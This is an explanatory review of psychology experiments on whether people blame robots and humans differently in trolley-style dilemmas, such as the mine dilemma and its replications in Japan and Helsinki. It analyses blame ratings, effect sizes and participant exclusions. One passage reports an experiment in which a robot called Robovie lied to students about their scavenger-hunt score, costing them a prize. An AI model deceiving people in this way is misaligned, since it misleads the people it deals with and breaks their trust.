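# Why people judge robots differently in moral dilemmas: the follow-up studies by Bertram Malle's group

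## The 2015 experiments and the difference they found

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, study how people judge robots that make moral decisions. They and various colleagues have mainly used moral dilemmas, short stories in which an agent must choose between two options that each result in deaths. Some participants read the story with a human as the agent, and others read the same story with a robot.

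In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) published the first comparison of how people judge robots and humans in moral dilemmas. Participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of several, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. In most of its later work on dilemmas, the group has tried to reproduce or explain this difference.

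### The mine dilemma

The story is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to another track, where it will kill one. The obligation to save people in danger conflicts with the prohibition on harming someone to save them. Malle and Scheutz's group set their version, called the mine dilemma, in a coal mine.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) prints the story paragraph by paragraph. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is checking the rail control system for the trains that carry workers through the mine. The agent notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its path, it will crash into a massive wall and kill all four. If it is switched onto a side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will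 strike and kill a single miner who is working there, wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool. The agent needs to decide whether to switch the train, and the last sentence of the story gives the decision.

The agent either switches the train (the action), which kills one person and saves four, or refrains (the inaction), and the four die. The agent is either a repairman or a robot, so there are four stories, which differ only in the agent and the decision. The robot notices what the repairman notices and has the same switch available. So if readers judge the two differently for the same decision, the cause must lie in what readers assume about robots and repairmen.

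### Norms, wrongness and blame

"Judging differently" can mean several things, and the 2015 paper asked for three kinds of judgment. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of research in moral psychology, describes what separates them. (Malle's scheme has a fourth class, simple evaluations of good and bad, which plays no part here.)

A norm judgment concerns what an agent may, should or must not do, such as whether it is permissible for the robot to switch the train. People typically make such judgments about intentional actions that nobody has yet performed, and they use them to advise, warn or teach. They mainly consider the action itself. Norm judgments also tend to be all or nothing. Malle searched a billion-word collection of American English and found "bad" in phrases of degree, such as "pretty bad" or "worse", 216 times more often than in plain yes-or-no use. For "permissible"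 and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5.

People make wrongness judgments about intentional acts that have already happened. They consider the agent's state of mind as well as the act, and a good enough reason can mean the act wasn't wrong. Malle's example is a father who hurts his daughter because he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

Blame is a judgment about the agent, and it comes in degrees. Participants in the group's experiments typically rate how much blame the agent deserves, on a scale from none to the most possible. According to Malle, people use more information for this judgment than for either of the other two: the outcome, the agent's part in causing it, whether the agent acted intentionally and for what reasons, and whether the agent could and should have prevented the outcome.

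Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, had already proposed a sequence of steps by which people assign blame. An observer notices that an event has violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If nobody did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. If an agent did, the observer asks whether the agent meant to. For an intentional act, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blame ranges from minimal if they justify the act to maximal if they do not. For an unintentional event, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and could have done so (capacity).

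Under the theory, judgments in the mine dilemma should depend mostly on reasons, because both decisions are deliberate. A repairman who switches the train can say that he saved four miners, while one who refrains can say that he was not willing to kill a man who had been in no danger. Capacity plausibly matters too, especially after inaction. The repairman did not want the four miners to die, but an observer may wonder whether a person in that position was really able to do what was needed to save them. Observers might excuse a man on those grounds but not a machine, or they might attribute different reasons to the two.

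Two agents may break the same rule in the same way and still deserve different amounts of blame, because one had a better reason or less of a choice. A difference in blame alone is therefore weak evidence that people hold the two agents to different norms.

People are also expected to justify blame, which is mostly not true of the other judgments. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe point out that a speaker can call something "just wrong" without explaining why, but someone who blames a person and declines to give reasons has broken the rules of blaming. Others expect reasons because blame can damage its target. If that is right, participants should be able to explain their blame ratings, and the group later asked them to.

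Some studies have found less difference between the three judgments. Malle's review cites O'Hara and colleagues (2010), who obtained very similar ratings whether they asked if a violation was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), who found no average differences among a similar set of terms. Malle replies that these studies asked about acts already performed and used only rating scales, which may have led participants to read a question about permissibility as one about wrongness. His reply is reasonable, but he grants that nobody has yet run the full comparison needed to settle the question.

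### What the two experiments found

The 2015 paper reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants judged permissibility without knowing what the agent would do, and judged wrongness and blame after learning the decision.

Most of them considered the sacrifice permissible for a human. Malle's review gives some percentages for the version in which the agent throws a switch, but it refers only to "the protagonist" and does not compare human with robot. Of those asked about permissibility, 65% said that switching was permissible. Among participants who were told the decision, 49% called switching morally wrong and 15% called not switching morally wrong. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35% should have called switching wrong. The 14-point difference suggests that some people will permit an act in advance but condemn it once someone has done it. Different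 people answered the two questions, so the results do not show any individual changing their mind.

Judgments of the human and the robot differed most on blame. Participants blamed the human more for acting than for failing to act. Malle and Scheutz summarise the 2015 result for the robot as the reverse, with more blame for inaction than for action. Wrongness judgments in 2015 also differed between human and robot. Participants' education, religiosity and political orientation did not alter the pattern.

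Most participants were willing to judge a robot, and they mostly judged it much as they judged a man facing the same dilemma. About 30%, however, rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent.

### Two claims in one title

The paper is subtitled *People Apply Different Moral Norms to Human and Robot Agents*. According to its abstract, people expect the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and they blame a robot more than a human for not making it.

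The first claim is about norms. Of the study's three questions, only the one about permissibility directly measures a norm judgment, and it doesn't quite measure whether people expect the robot to switch the train. Expecting the robot to switch the train is closer to saying that it should than that it may, and Malle's own review places "permissible" and "should" in different categories. Wrongness judgments help somewhat, since a person who calls the robot's inaction wrong presumably thinks it should have acted. But by Malle's account, people already consider the agent's reasons when they judge wrongness, so these judgments don't measure the norm alone.

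The second claim rests on the blame ratings and does not depend on the first. People could hold a man and a robot to the same norm, that both should switch the train, and still blame the man less for failing to, because they can imagine how terrible it would be to kill someone and see no such excuse for the robot. The subtitle describes the whole pattern as a difference in norms, but the blame ratings do not establish that much.

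### Reading the blame result

Statisticians call the blame pattern an interaction between agent and decision because the effect of the decision depends on who made it. In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100, the human receives 50 points of blame for action and 30 for inaction, while the robot receives 30 for action and 40 for inaction. Action raises the human's blame by 20 points and lowers the robot's by 10. The human-robot asymmetry is the difference between those two effects, which is 30 points here. If people had simply blamed the robot 15 points less than the human for either decision, there would be a difference between the agents but no asymmetry.

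The same 30 points can be divided in another way. The human gets 20 points more than the robot for action, which is the action gap. The robot gets 10 points more than the human for inaction, which is the inaction gap. The two gaps always add up to the asymmetry:

(human action − human inaction) − (robot action − robot inaction) = action gap + inaction gap

An asymmetry can therefore come from the gap for action alone or the gap for inaction alone, and it matters which. Suppose three in ten participants reject the robot as a moral agent and give it zero blame for either decision. If the rest judge it exactly like the human, at 50 for action and 30 for inaction, the robot's averages fall to 35 and 21. The robot then gets 15 points less blame than the human for action and 9 points less for inaction, which is an asymmetry of 6 points, although nobody has applied a special standard to robots.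 But zero ratings can't make the robot's average blame higher than the human's, so the 2015 finding that people blamed the robot more for inaction is harder to dismiss than the asymmetry as a whole.

A gap between two groups' average ratings is hard to interpret without knowing how widely individual ratings vary. Researchers therefore often report an effect size, d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual ratings. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a gap of 10 points gives a d of 0.33. If the ratings are also bell-shaped, a random person from the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

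Malle and Scheutz describe the asymmetry as relatively small, so the size of the 2015 sample matters. The two experiments had 316 participants in total. If each participant judged one agent and one decision, as in the group's 2016 experiments, each of the four stories had at most about 40 participants on average in each experiment. Comparing two groups of 40 gives a margin of error of roughly 0.44 in d on either side, which is larger than a small effect. The margin for the interaction is wider still because it involves four averages. With samples this small, a chance result in the first experiment could easily be mistaken for a real effect, and a second experiment could easily miss a real effect of this size.

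### What remained open

The 2015 data could not show whether the difference would return with new participants or hold outside the United States. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz point out in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021) that all the earlier studies had taken place in the United States.

It was also unclear what kind of robot participants had imagined. They had read the words "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" but had seen no picture. Malle and Scheutz later wondered whether people had imagined something like R2-D2, the helpful robot in the *Star Wars* films, or something like HAL, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Participants who imagined different robots could have given the same rating for quite different reasons, and the average ratings would not show this.

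The largest gap in the 2015 experiments was that they didn't establish why people blamed the robot more than the human for leaving the train on its course. People might hold robots to a stricter duty to save the greater number. Or they might hold both to the same duty but excuse the human because they understand a person's reluctance to kill. They might also assume that a robot calculates better, or feels nothing, and so has less of an excuse when four people die.

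## What participants said when asked for their reasons, 2016

If people excuse a repairman but not a robot for leaving the train on its course, some may say so when asked to explain their judgments. Malle's group has asked for explanations since its first experiments with the mine dilemma. In Malle and Scheutz's three 2016 experiments, which added drawings of the agent to the story, participants first chose between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong" and typed their reason. They then rated how much blame the agent deserved and typed an explanation of their rating.

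Scheutz and Malle explain in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that such answers might show whether people apply their ordinary moral intuitions to a robot or have to think the matter through afresh. If they apply their ordinary intuitions, they should justify their judgments of a robot much as they justify their judgments of a human, whereas thinking it through should lead them to give different justifications for the robot, with more of their reasoning spelled out.

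### The same kinds of reason for both agents

In the conference paper *Moral Judgments of Human vs. Robot Agents*, Voiklis, Kim, Cusimano and Malle (2016) compared how people justified their judgments of permissibility, wrongness and blame for human and robot agents. They found that people gave the same kinds of reason for both. To explain why a decision was or wasn't wrong, people mostly wrote about consequences and prohibitions, such as the number of deaths or the rule against killing. To explain blame, they mostly wrote about the agent's mind, including its ability to think and choose. Voiklis and colleagues concluded that people extend their ordinary moral thinking to robots, though perhaps with different norms.

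Malle and Scheutz describe the explanations from the 2015 experiments similarly. Roughly 30% of participants dismissed the idea of an artificial moral agent. Most of the others judged the robot and the human on the number of people saved or killed, whether the action or inaction was permissible, and the agent's capacity to choose.

The reasons participants gave for blame fit the group's theory, in which blame depends on what the agent intended and could have done. People who are willing to blame a robot apparently think about it in those terms too.

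The similarity counts against the idea that people judge robots by altogether different criteria, but it does not explain the human-robot asymmetry. A count of the kinds of reason people give would miss differences in how they judge the decision or weigh a reason. Someone who writes that the robot killed a man and someone who writes that it saved four both cite consequences, although they probably disagree about the decision. Two people can also cite the same prohibition on killing but give it different weight, if one thinks four lives outweigh it when a machine decides.

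### Whether a robot has discretion

People may judge the repairman and the robot differently because they think the man is free to decide for himself whether he is willing to kill someone, while the robot has no such choice and is there to do a job. Some participants' explanations seem to support this, but a remark such as "it's only a machine" can mean several things.

It may mean that the robot cannot choose. People who believe this have no real decision to evaluate, so under the group's theory of blame they should blame the robot little or not at all, whether or not it switches the train.

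The participant may instead accept that the robot compares the options and selects one, but think that it only follows its program and could not have selected the other. It is less clear how much the participant would then blame the robot. If the participant assumes that the program is supposed to keep miners alive, leaving the train on its course looks like a malfunction, and the participant might blame the robot the way people blame faulty brakes for a crash.

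A participant who blames the programmers can think the decision was terrible and still give the robot a blame rating of zero.

Malle and Scheutz grouped participants who denied that the robot had moral capacities and those who held its programmers responsible in one category, so the rates they report do not show how common each view was. They also give no separate figure for people who said that the robot only follows its program. Not every mention of choice belongs in the combined category, since participants also wrote about choice when they judged the human.

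The blame ratings from 2015 show how far a lack of discretion could go as an explanation. Scheutz and Malle give the averages: the human received 60 points for action and 12 for inaction, and the robot received 40 and 29. (The robot's blame for inaction was thus higher than the human's, but not higher than its own blame for action, as Malle and Scheutz's later summary of the 2015 result would suggest. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, describe the robot more accurately as receiving "almost as much blame for refraining as for taking action".)

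A lack of discretion could explain why the robot received 20 points less blame than the human for acting. It cannot by itself explain why the robot received 17 points more blame for not acting, because an agent with no choice should get less blame for that too. The explanation works only if people also assume that the robot was supposed to save the four miners, which is a stricter norm than they seem to apply to the repairman. Explaining the inaction gap by discretion therefore still requires showing that people hold robots to a different norm, or at least that they expect a robot to follow the norm where they would excuse a human.

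### Participants who reject the robot as a moral agent

In the 2016 experiments, pairs of coders marked the written explanations that explicitly rejected the artificial agent as a target of moral judgment. The coders agreed well, with a kappa above 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Across the three experiments, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame. Fewer, 16.9%, 16.5% and 11.8%, rejected them as targets of wrongness judgments. According to Malle and Scheutz, this is because blame is a judgment of the agent rather than the action. A person can consistently say that switching the train was wrong but that it makes no sense to blame the machine that switched it.

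The lower rates in the third experiment may only reflect a different way of counting. Two of its seven groups judged a human. If the published rates are shares of all participants, including these two groups, the rates among those who judged an artificial agent would be about 32% for blame and 17% for wrongness, nearly the same as in the other two experiments.

The machine's appearance seems to have made some difference. Among participants in the third experiment who saw a picture, 45% rejected a stationary "Artificial Intelligence" as a target of blame, compared with 26% for the two robots. These participants read about an imaginary machine, but researchers found a similar split when students met a real robot. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that a robot called Robovie lied to 40 students about their score in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20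 prize. About 65% said that Robovie was at least somewhat morally accountable for lying, and about a third did not.

### What zero ratings do to an average

Participants who reject the robot as a moral agent often set the blame scale to zero, and these zeros can reverse the comparison with the human. Suppose 35 of 100 participants give the robot zero and the other 65 give it an average of 48 points. The robot's overall average is then 65 × 48 / 100, or about 31. If the human's average is 40, the robot appears to get 9 points less blame than the human, although the participants who are willing to blame it give it 8 points more.

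In the first 2016 experiment, among participants who saw a single picture, the mechanical-looking robot averaged 27.8 points of blame across both decisions and the human 38.7, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference disappeared when Malle and Scheutz left out the 56 participants who had rejected the robot as a target of blame, but the human-robot asymmetry stayed the same. Rejection can therefore explain why a robot gets less blame overall, though it did not produce the asymmetry.

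The 2015 averages look rather different without the participants who reject the robot as a moral agent. If 30% of those who judged the robot gave it zero blame whichever decision it made, the others must have averaged about 57 points for action and 41 for inaction, compared with 60 and 12 for the human. The action gap would shrink from 20 points to 3, and the inaction gap would grow from 17 to 29. This calculation is rough, since not everyone who rejects the robot gives it exactly zero. But it suggests that people who accept a robot as a moral agent may blame it about as much as a human for sacrificing the one miner, and much more for letting the four die.

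The same correction does not remove the 2015 difference in wrongness judgments. Scheutz and Malle report that in the second 2015 experiment, 49% of participants called the human's action wrong and only 13% called the robot's wrong. Even if 30% of those judging the robot had answered "not morally wrong" only because they rejected it, the share among the rest would be about 19%. For inaction, 15% called the human's choice wrong and 30% called the robot's wrong, and rejection could only have lowered the robot's figure. The groups were small, though, and the 2016 experiments did not reproduce the asymmetry in wrongness.

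In the second 2016 experiment, Malle and Scheutz found that more participants rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent after inaction (27.6%) than after action (22.0%). Both figures are below the overall rate of 32.5%, so they must be shares of all participants, including the quarter who judged the human. Among those who judged an artificial agent, the rates would be about 37% after inaction and 29% after action. The extra zeros after inaction would have made any inaction gap look smaller. In the other two experiments, the decision made no significant difference to the rate of rejection.

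Malle and Scheutz therefore analysed each experiment twice, once with everybody and once without those who rejected the artificial agents. They say that the second analysis gives the cleanest comparison of how people evaluate humans and robots. It removes the misleading zeros, but it can also make the two groups differ. The researchers assigned participants at random to judge the human or the robot, so the groups should have been alike at the start. The second analysis removes a third of one group and nobody from the other. People who are willing to blame a robot may be readier to blame anyone, or may care more about the number of deaths, and people without these tendencies remain in the group that judged the human. The two analyses suit different questions, and a result is more convincing if it appears in both.

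### Stated reasons and actual causes

People wrote their explanations after making the judgment, so the reasons they gave may not be what caused it. In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle acknowledge that some psychologists doubt whether people have any access to the basis of their moral judgments. They are more optimistic, because they think having to defend blame pushes people towards judgments based on evidence. But they also say that experiments are still lacking on the causal steps from thinking about an agent's mind to judging the agent.

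Voiklis and colleagues found that people explained their wrongness judgments mostly by consequences and prohibitions. Cushman (2008) compared the roles of consequences, causation, belief and desire in experiments, and found that judgments of wrongness and permissibility depended mainly on the agent's mental states, while blame also depended on the agent's causal connection to the harm. These findings can both be right. Every version of the mine story describes an agent who knows the facts and decides deliberately, so participants may rely on these facts about the agent without thinking them worth mentioning.

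Asking for reasons may also change later answers. In the 2016 experiments, participants explained their wrongness judgment before they rated blame, so someone who had just written that a robot is only a machine may have blamed it less as a result. A similar effect may have appeared in Scheutz and Malle's experiment, in which 199 participants judged one agent and then the other. The robot's action was called wrong by 33% of participants who judged the robot first, compared with 24% of those who had already judged a human. Scheutz and Malle speculate that the comparison makes people think about what kind of agent is deciding, and that fewer of them then find the robot culpable. The groups were small, but if this guess is right, some people consider a robot's limitations only when something reminds them to.

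*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a randomised experiment that varied how much agency (the ability to plan and act) and how much experience (the ability to feel) people perceived in a machine. Their judgments of the machine moved closer to their judgments of humans when they perceived more agency, but not when they perceived more experience. Because the experiment changed people's beliefs about the machine's capacities, it is better evidence than their written explanations that these beliefs affect their judgments. It does not settle the question of discretion, because a robot may be very good at planning and still have no freedom to depart from its program.

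## Repeating the experiment with pictures, in Japan and in other laboratories

If people's beliefs about a machine's abilities affect how they judge it, a drawing of the machine might affect their judgments too. For their 2016 experiments, Malle and Scheutz had an illustrator draw four agents for the mine dilemma: a stationary "Artificial Intelligence" that watches the mine through cameras, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot and a human repairman. Only the drawings differed between the two robots, not the text.

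### Four agents and two wordings

The first experiment had 633 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of them read the neutral wording, in which the agent decides whether to "switch the train onto the side rail". The other half read that the agent decides whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". Both wordings describe the same act, but the laboratory's earlier studies had suggested that the human-robot asymmetry disappears when the text draws attention to the victim.

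With the neutral wording, the human received 47.9 points of blame for action and 27.8 for inaction, while the mechanical robot received 24.0 for action and 31.4 for inaction. This interaction was statistically significant (p = .014, which means that chance alone would produce one this large about 14 times in 1,000). The asymmetry disappeared here too when the wording emphasised the victim, so a few words about the miner are apparently enough to cancel whatever makes people judge robots differently in this story.

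Participants blamed the humanoid robot and the AI more for action than for inaction, as they did the human. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that only a mechanical-looking robot produces the human-robot asymmetry, perhaps because the drawing makes people think of robots as rational and untroubled by guilt. Participants rated the two robots equally trustworthy and intelligent, so a preference for one of them does not explain the result. However, the evidence that the two robots differed from each other is weak. The mechanical robot got 7.4 points more blame for inaction than for action and the humanoid got 10.3 points less, but this difference was not significant (p = .11). The mechanical robot differed reliably from the human and the humanoid did not, but that is not enough to show a difference between the two robots.

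### A failure and a partial return

The second experiment had 941 participants and nearly the same design, with slightly different sets of pictures. The asymmetry did not reappear, even with the neutral wording. Participants blamed all four agents more for action than for inaction, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. The difference between these two was 4.7 points, compared with 27.5 in the first experiment.

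Malle and Scheutz call this a failure to replicate and point out that a real effect will sometimes fail to appear in a sample. This is especially true of small effects. But the second experiment was larger, with about 59 people for each combination of agent, decision and wording, compared with about 40 in the first, so it deserves more weight. Together, the two experiments suggest an asymmetry well below 27.5 points.

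In the third experiment, with 423 participants, the researchers kept only the neutral wording and changed the act. The agent now had to open a chute so a heavy cart would fall onto the tracks and slow the train. Some participants read only the text, and others also saw one picture. The asymmetry was again large, at 30.7 points for the robot without a picture and 22.8 for the pictured mechanical robot, but the statistical evidence was weak because each group had only about 30 people. For the pictured robot, p was .08. For the robot without a picture, the paper reports p = .031, which matches a one-sided test (one that counts only differences in the predicted direction). The two-sided test that the paper uses elsewhere would give about .06.

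Participants who saw no picture blamed the robot equally for both decisions, which is closer to the pattern for the mechanical robot than to that for the humanoid. Malle and Scheutz infer from this that people who read about a "state-of-the-art repair robot" imagine a mechanical one. Komatsu and colleagues later showed participants six pictures of robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. The answers were unrelated to how much participants blamed the robot. This is some evidence against the idea that appearance drives the asymmetry, although people may not remember exactly what they pictured while reading.

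None of the three experiments reproduced the 2015 asymmetry in wrongness. In the third, 24% of participants called the mechanical robot's inaction wrong and 18% called its action wrong, compared with 20% for the human's inaction and 25% for the human's action (p = .31). The differences were in the expected direction, but few people called any decision wrong. Malle and Scheutz attribute this partly to the dilemma, in which there is a reason for either choice.

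### The same story in Japan

Komatsu and colleagues expected Japanese participants to accept a robot as a moral agent more readily, and they expected norms to differ between countries because communities make them. They did not expect culture to affect blame, arguing that it depends on working out causes, intentions and reasons, which people do in much the same way everywhere. An earlier study by Komatsu had not found the American pattern of blame in Japan, but its methods differed in several ways from those of the original study.

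In the first new experiment, the researchers used a careful translation of the switch story and analysed answers from 503 adults recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. Of the 240 who judged the robot, 16.3% rejected it as a moral agent, about half the average rate of 32.0% in the 2016 experiments. The researchers excluded these people from the blame analysis. The remaining participants gave the human an average of 38.3 points of blame for action and 22.0 for inaction, and the robot 36.3 and 30.4. The interaction between agent and decision narrowly missed significance (p = .06), but the robot received significantly more blame than the human for inaction, by 8.4 points (d = 0.30).

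The second experiment ran in both countries at once, with 786 Japanese students and 499 Americans from Mechanical Turk. It used a chute story in which the single miner falls through the chute and dies, a more graphic death than in the switch story. The rejection rate was 18.7% in Japan and 25.1% in the United States. Across both countries, the remaining participants blamed the human and the robot almost equally for acting (41.2 and 42.4), but blamed the robot more for not acting (23.7, against 14.3 for the human). This pattern did not differ significantly between the countries.

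The samples look less alike when taken separately. The inaction gap had a d of 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, and the American gap was not significant on its own, even though the effect was discovered with American participants. Komatsu and colleagues reply that the American sample was 40% smaller, and that the chute story had produced a d of 0.43 in the 2016 experiment and 0.42 in unpublished data from 266 people.

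The point about sample size is fair. If the two decisions had equal numbers of participants, the American figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.27, so it is compatible with both no gap and the Japanese figure. But the same uncertainty weakens the paper's main claim, that blame is parallel in the two countries. The American gap could be half the Japanese one or equal to it, and it would be hard to tell which from an experiment of this size.

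Their other reply concerns participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. According to Komatsu and colleagues, blame for inaction is most meaningful among these people, because for them inaction breaks a norm. They blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human (d = 0.51 in the United States and 0.58 in Japan). This analysis is less convincing than a planned test would be, because it followed up a weak result, but it bears closely on the difference between norms and blame. These participants had all given the same answer to the norm question, whichever agent they judged, and they still blamed the robot more. They could still have felt that the robot had the stronger duty, however, because they had said only that the agent may open the chute, not that it must.

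### What became of the norm claim

Komatsu and colleagues also re-examined the permissibility answers behind the 2015 paper's claim about norms. In the first of that paper's two experiments, with 127 participants, 73.5% permitted the robot to switch the train and 65.4% permitted the human to, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .36). The margin of error on that difference is about 16 points either way, so the answers are very weak evidence of a difference in norms, though they do not rule one out.

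The newer permissibility results depend on the country:

| Sample in Komatsu and colleagues | Robot may intervene | Human may intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, switch | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% |
| United States, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% |

The researchers had predicted a difference only in Japan. People there tend to keep the same social relationships for life, which may make sacrificing someone harder to accept, and this should matter less when a robot decides. The chute results fit the prediction. The comparison for the switch story did not support it, because the Japanese difference of 9.9 points was statistically indistinguishable from the 8.1-point difference in the American answers from 2015. The claim was first made about Americans, but neither set of American answers shows a reliable difference.

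Hristova and Grinberg's *Should Robots Kill?* tested more directly whether people "expect" an agent to make the sacrifice. Its 159 participants read about a man, a humanoid robot or an automated system in a metallurgical plant, and said whether the agent should kill one worker to save five. The share who said yes was 70% for the man, 76% for the robot and 80% for the system, but these differences were not significant. After learning that the agent had made the sacrifice, participants rated it more permissible for the robot than for the man (4.5 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale). The experiment included no version in which the agent refrains, so it can't test the asymmetry in blame.

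### Two patterns under one name

The blame results held up better than the norm results, but "the human-robot asymmetry" does not describe the same thing in each experiment. In the first 2016 experiment the action gap was 47.9 − 24.0 = 23.9 points and the inaction gap was 31.4 − 27.8 = 3.6. Nearly all of the asymmetry came from people blaming the robot less for killing one miner. In the first Japanese experiment the action gap was 38.3 − 36.3 = 2.0 and the inaction gap was 30.4 − 22.0 = 8.4, so most of it came from people blaming the robot more for letting four die. The other experiments divide in the same way:

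| Experiment | Action gap | Inaction gap |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first, neutral wording | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third, text only | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third, mechanical robot pictured | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first, Japan | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second, both countries | −1.2 | 9.4 |

The 2016 averages include people who reject the robot as a moral agent, but the 2021 averages do not. As in the 2015 data, these people's zero ratings widen the action gap and narrow the inaction gap, which could produce this contrast.

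A rough calculation suggests how much they matter. In the first 2016 experiment, 56 participants, about 35% of those who judged the mechanical robot, rejected it as a target of blame. If they all gave zero, the others must have averaged 24.0 / 0.65, or about 37 points, for action and 31.4 / 0.65, or about 48, for inaction. The action gap then falls from 23.9 points to about 11, and the inaction gap rises from 3.6 to about 20. If the 56 gave 10 points on average, the two gaps are about equal, at roughly 16 and 15.

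Conversely, if the 16.3% of Japanese participants who rejected the robot had been kept in the analysis and counted as zeros, the robot's averages would have been about 30 for action and 25 for inaction. The action gap would then have been about 8 points and the inaction gap about 3.5, the latter almost the same as in 2016.

So the choice of which participants to count explains much of the contrast, but not all of it, and can determine which of the two gaps looks larger. Even with the most generous correction, the 2016 participants blamed the mechanical robot about 11 points less than the human for acting, while the Japanese participants blamed the two almost equally. With about 40 people in each group in 2016, and fewer after the exclusions, a difference of that size could still be due to chance. Only the inaction gap appears in all five rows under both ways of counting, though it is small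 when everyone is included.

### An AI program at the switch

Zhang and colleagues, who had no part in the original work, ran three experiments with undergraduates and got mixed results. In the first, 195 students read a trolley problem in which either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" could divert a trolley from five people towards one. On average, they blamed the AI more than the worker (44.0 points against 31.6), and neither agent's blame depended significantly on the decision. The AI received 46.3 points for action and 41.6 for inaction, and the worker received 31.4 and 31.9. For inaction, the AI therefore received about 10 points more blame than the worker, much as in Japan, but the gap for action was even larger, at about 15 points, so there was no human-robot asymmetry.

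In the third experiment, 236 students judged the trolley problem together with a footbridge version, in which the agent pushes someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. This time the trolley results looked much more like the Japanese ones. The worker received 47.7 points for action and 34.0 for inaction, and the AI 44.4 for each, which gives an action gap of 3.3 and an inaction gap of 10.4. But the interaction was again not significant. The footbridge story produced no reliable difference between the agents here or in the second experiment, which used it alone with 194 students. (It is admittedly hard to picture an AI program pushing anyone off a bridge.)

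Malle and Scheutz had also found no asymmetry for an agent they called an AI, so these results are less of a contradiction than they seem. The results suggest that the asymmetry does not extend to every machine in a trolley problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the results of the first experiment to a general aversion to machines making moral decisions, but acknowledge that they did not test this explanation.

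### Rescues without the option of doing nothing

In the mine dilemma, the agent can save more people only by acting. People might therefore blame an idle robot for seeming useless in an emergency, however many lives are at stake. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) removed this possibility with a dilemma in which the agent acts either way. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three fall into the water, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the motorboaters or the fisherman.

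The group, based mainly in Helsinki, ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey that about 19,000 people answered. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers approved of the robot about one point less, on a seven-point scale, when it rescued the two drunk men than when it rescued the innocent fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.3 points and not significant. Participants wanted the robot to save the smaller number, which counts against the idea that people always expect robots to maximise the number of lives saved.

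The mine dilemma doesn't involve guilt, so the closest comparison is the last experiment, in which the crews of both boats were drunk or both were sober. Its 915 participants found it less acceptable for a humanoid robot than for a human to rescue one person instead of two (d = 0.26), but judged the robot and the human alike when they rescued two. People can therefore judge robots more harshly than humans for saving fewer people even when the robots act, so a dislike of idle robots can't fully explain the inaction gap.

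Appearance had a different effect than in the 2016 experiments. Sundvall and colleagues compared a humanoid robot with a floating drone and varied whether the text described each as having human-like independent thought. Participants judged every version of the robots more harshly for rescuing the drunk men than for rescuing the fisherman, except the drone without such thought. In the mine dilemma, people judged the machine-like robot differently from a human but treated the humanoid much like one. The Helsinki experiments used descriptions instead of drawings and asked about approval instead of blame, which may explain part of the difference.

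When Sundvall and colleagues combined the results of their experiments, the number of people saved affected judgments of the robot about as much as judgments of the human. Participants preferred both agents to rescue two people rather than one, and the innocent rather than the guilty. They judged the robot more harshly than the human mainly when it made the choice they disapproved of in either agent. The researchers conclude that people seem to expect both to follow the same norms and are less forgiving when a robot breaks them. But nobody in the lifeguard story has to kill anyone, so the experiments don't show whether people hold robots and humans to the same prohibition on killing.

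## Testing the explanations and combining the studies, 2017 to 2026

The inaction gap, the most consistent difference in the mine experiments, could arise because people hold robots to a stricter norm or because they make an excuse for humans that they don't make for robots. Malle's group came to favour the second explanation.

### The human's hard decision

Malle sets out the hypothesis in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, a set of slides from 2019. In this account, people who read about the repairman imagine going through his decision and find that sacrificing somebody feels very difficult. Leaving the train on its course then seems understandable, so they blame him less for it. They do not imagine the robot's decision in this way, so they have no similar reason to blame it less.

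Malle calls this difficulty a justification, but it is more like an excuse, because a reader can sympathise with the repairman and still think he should have switched the train. Scheutz and Malle give much the same explanation in the published version of their chapter (2021), writing that people cannot imagine an artificial agent's experience.

If the hypothesis is right, people should want the robot and the human to make the same choice, and should blame them about equally for switching the train. Blame should differ only when they do nothing, because the difficulty of killing a man explains why someone would refrain but not why someone would go ahead. The averages from Japan fit this prediction well. The large differences in blame for switching found in 2016 fit it less well, although people who reject the robot as a moral agent may account for much of them.

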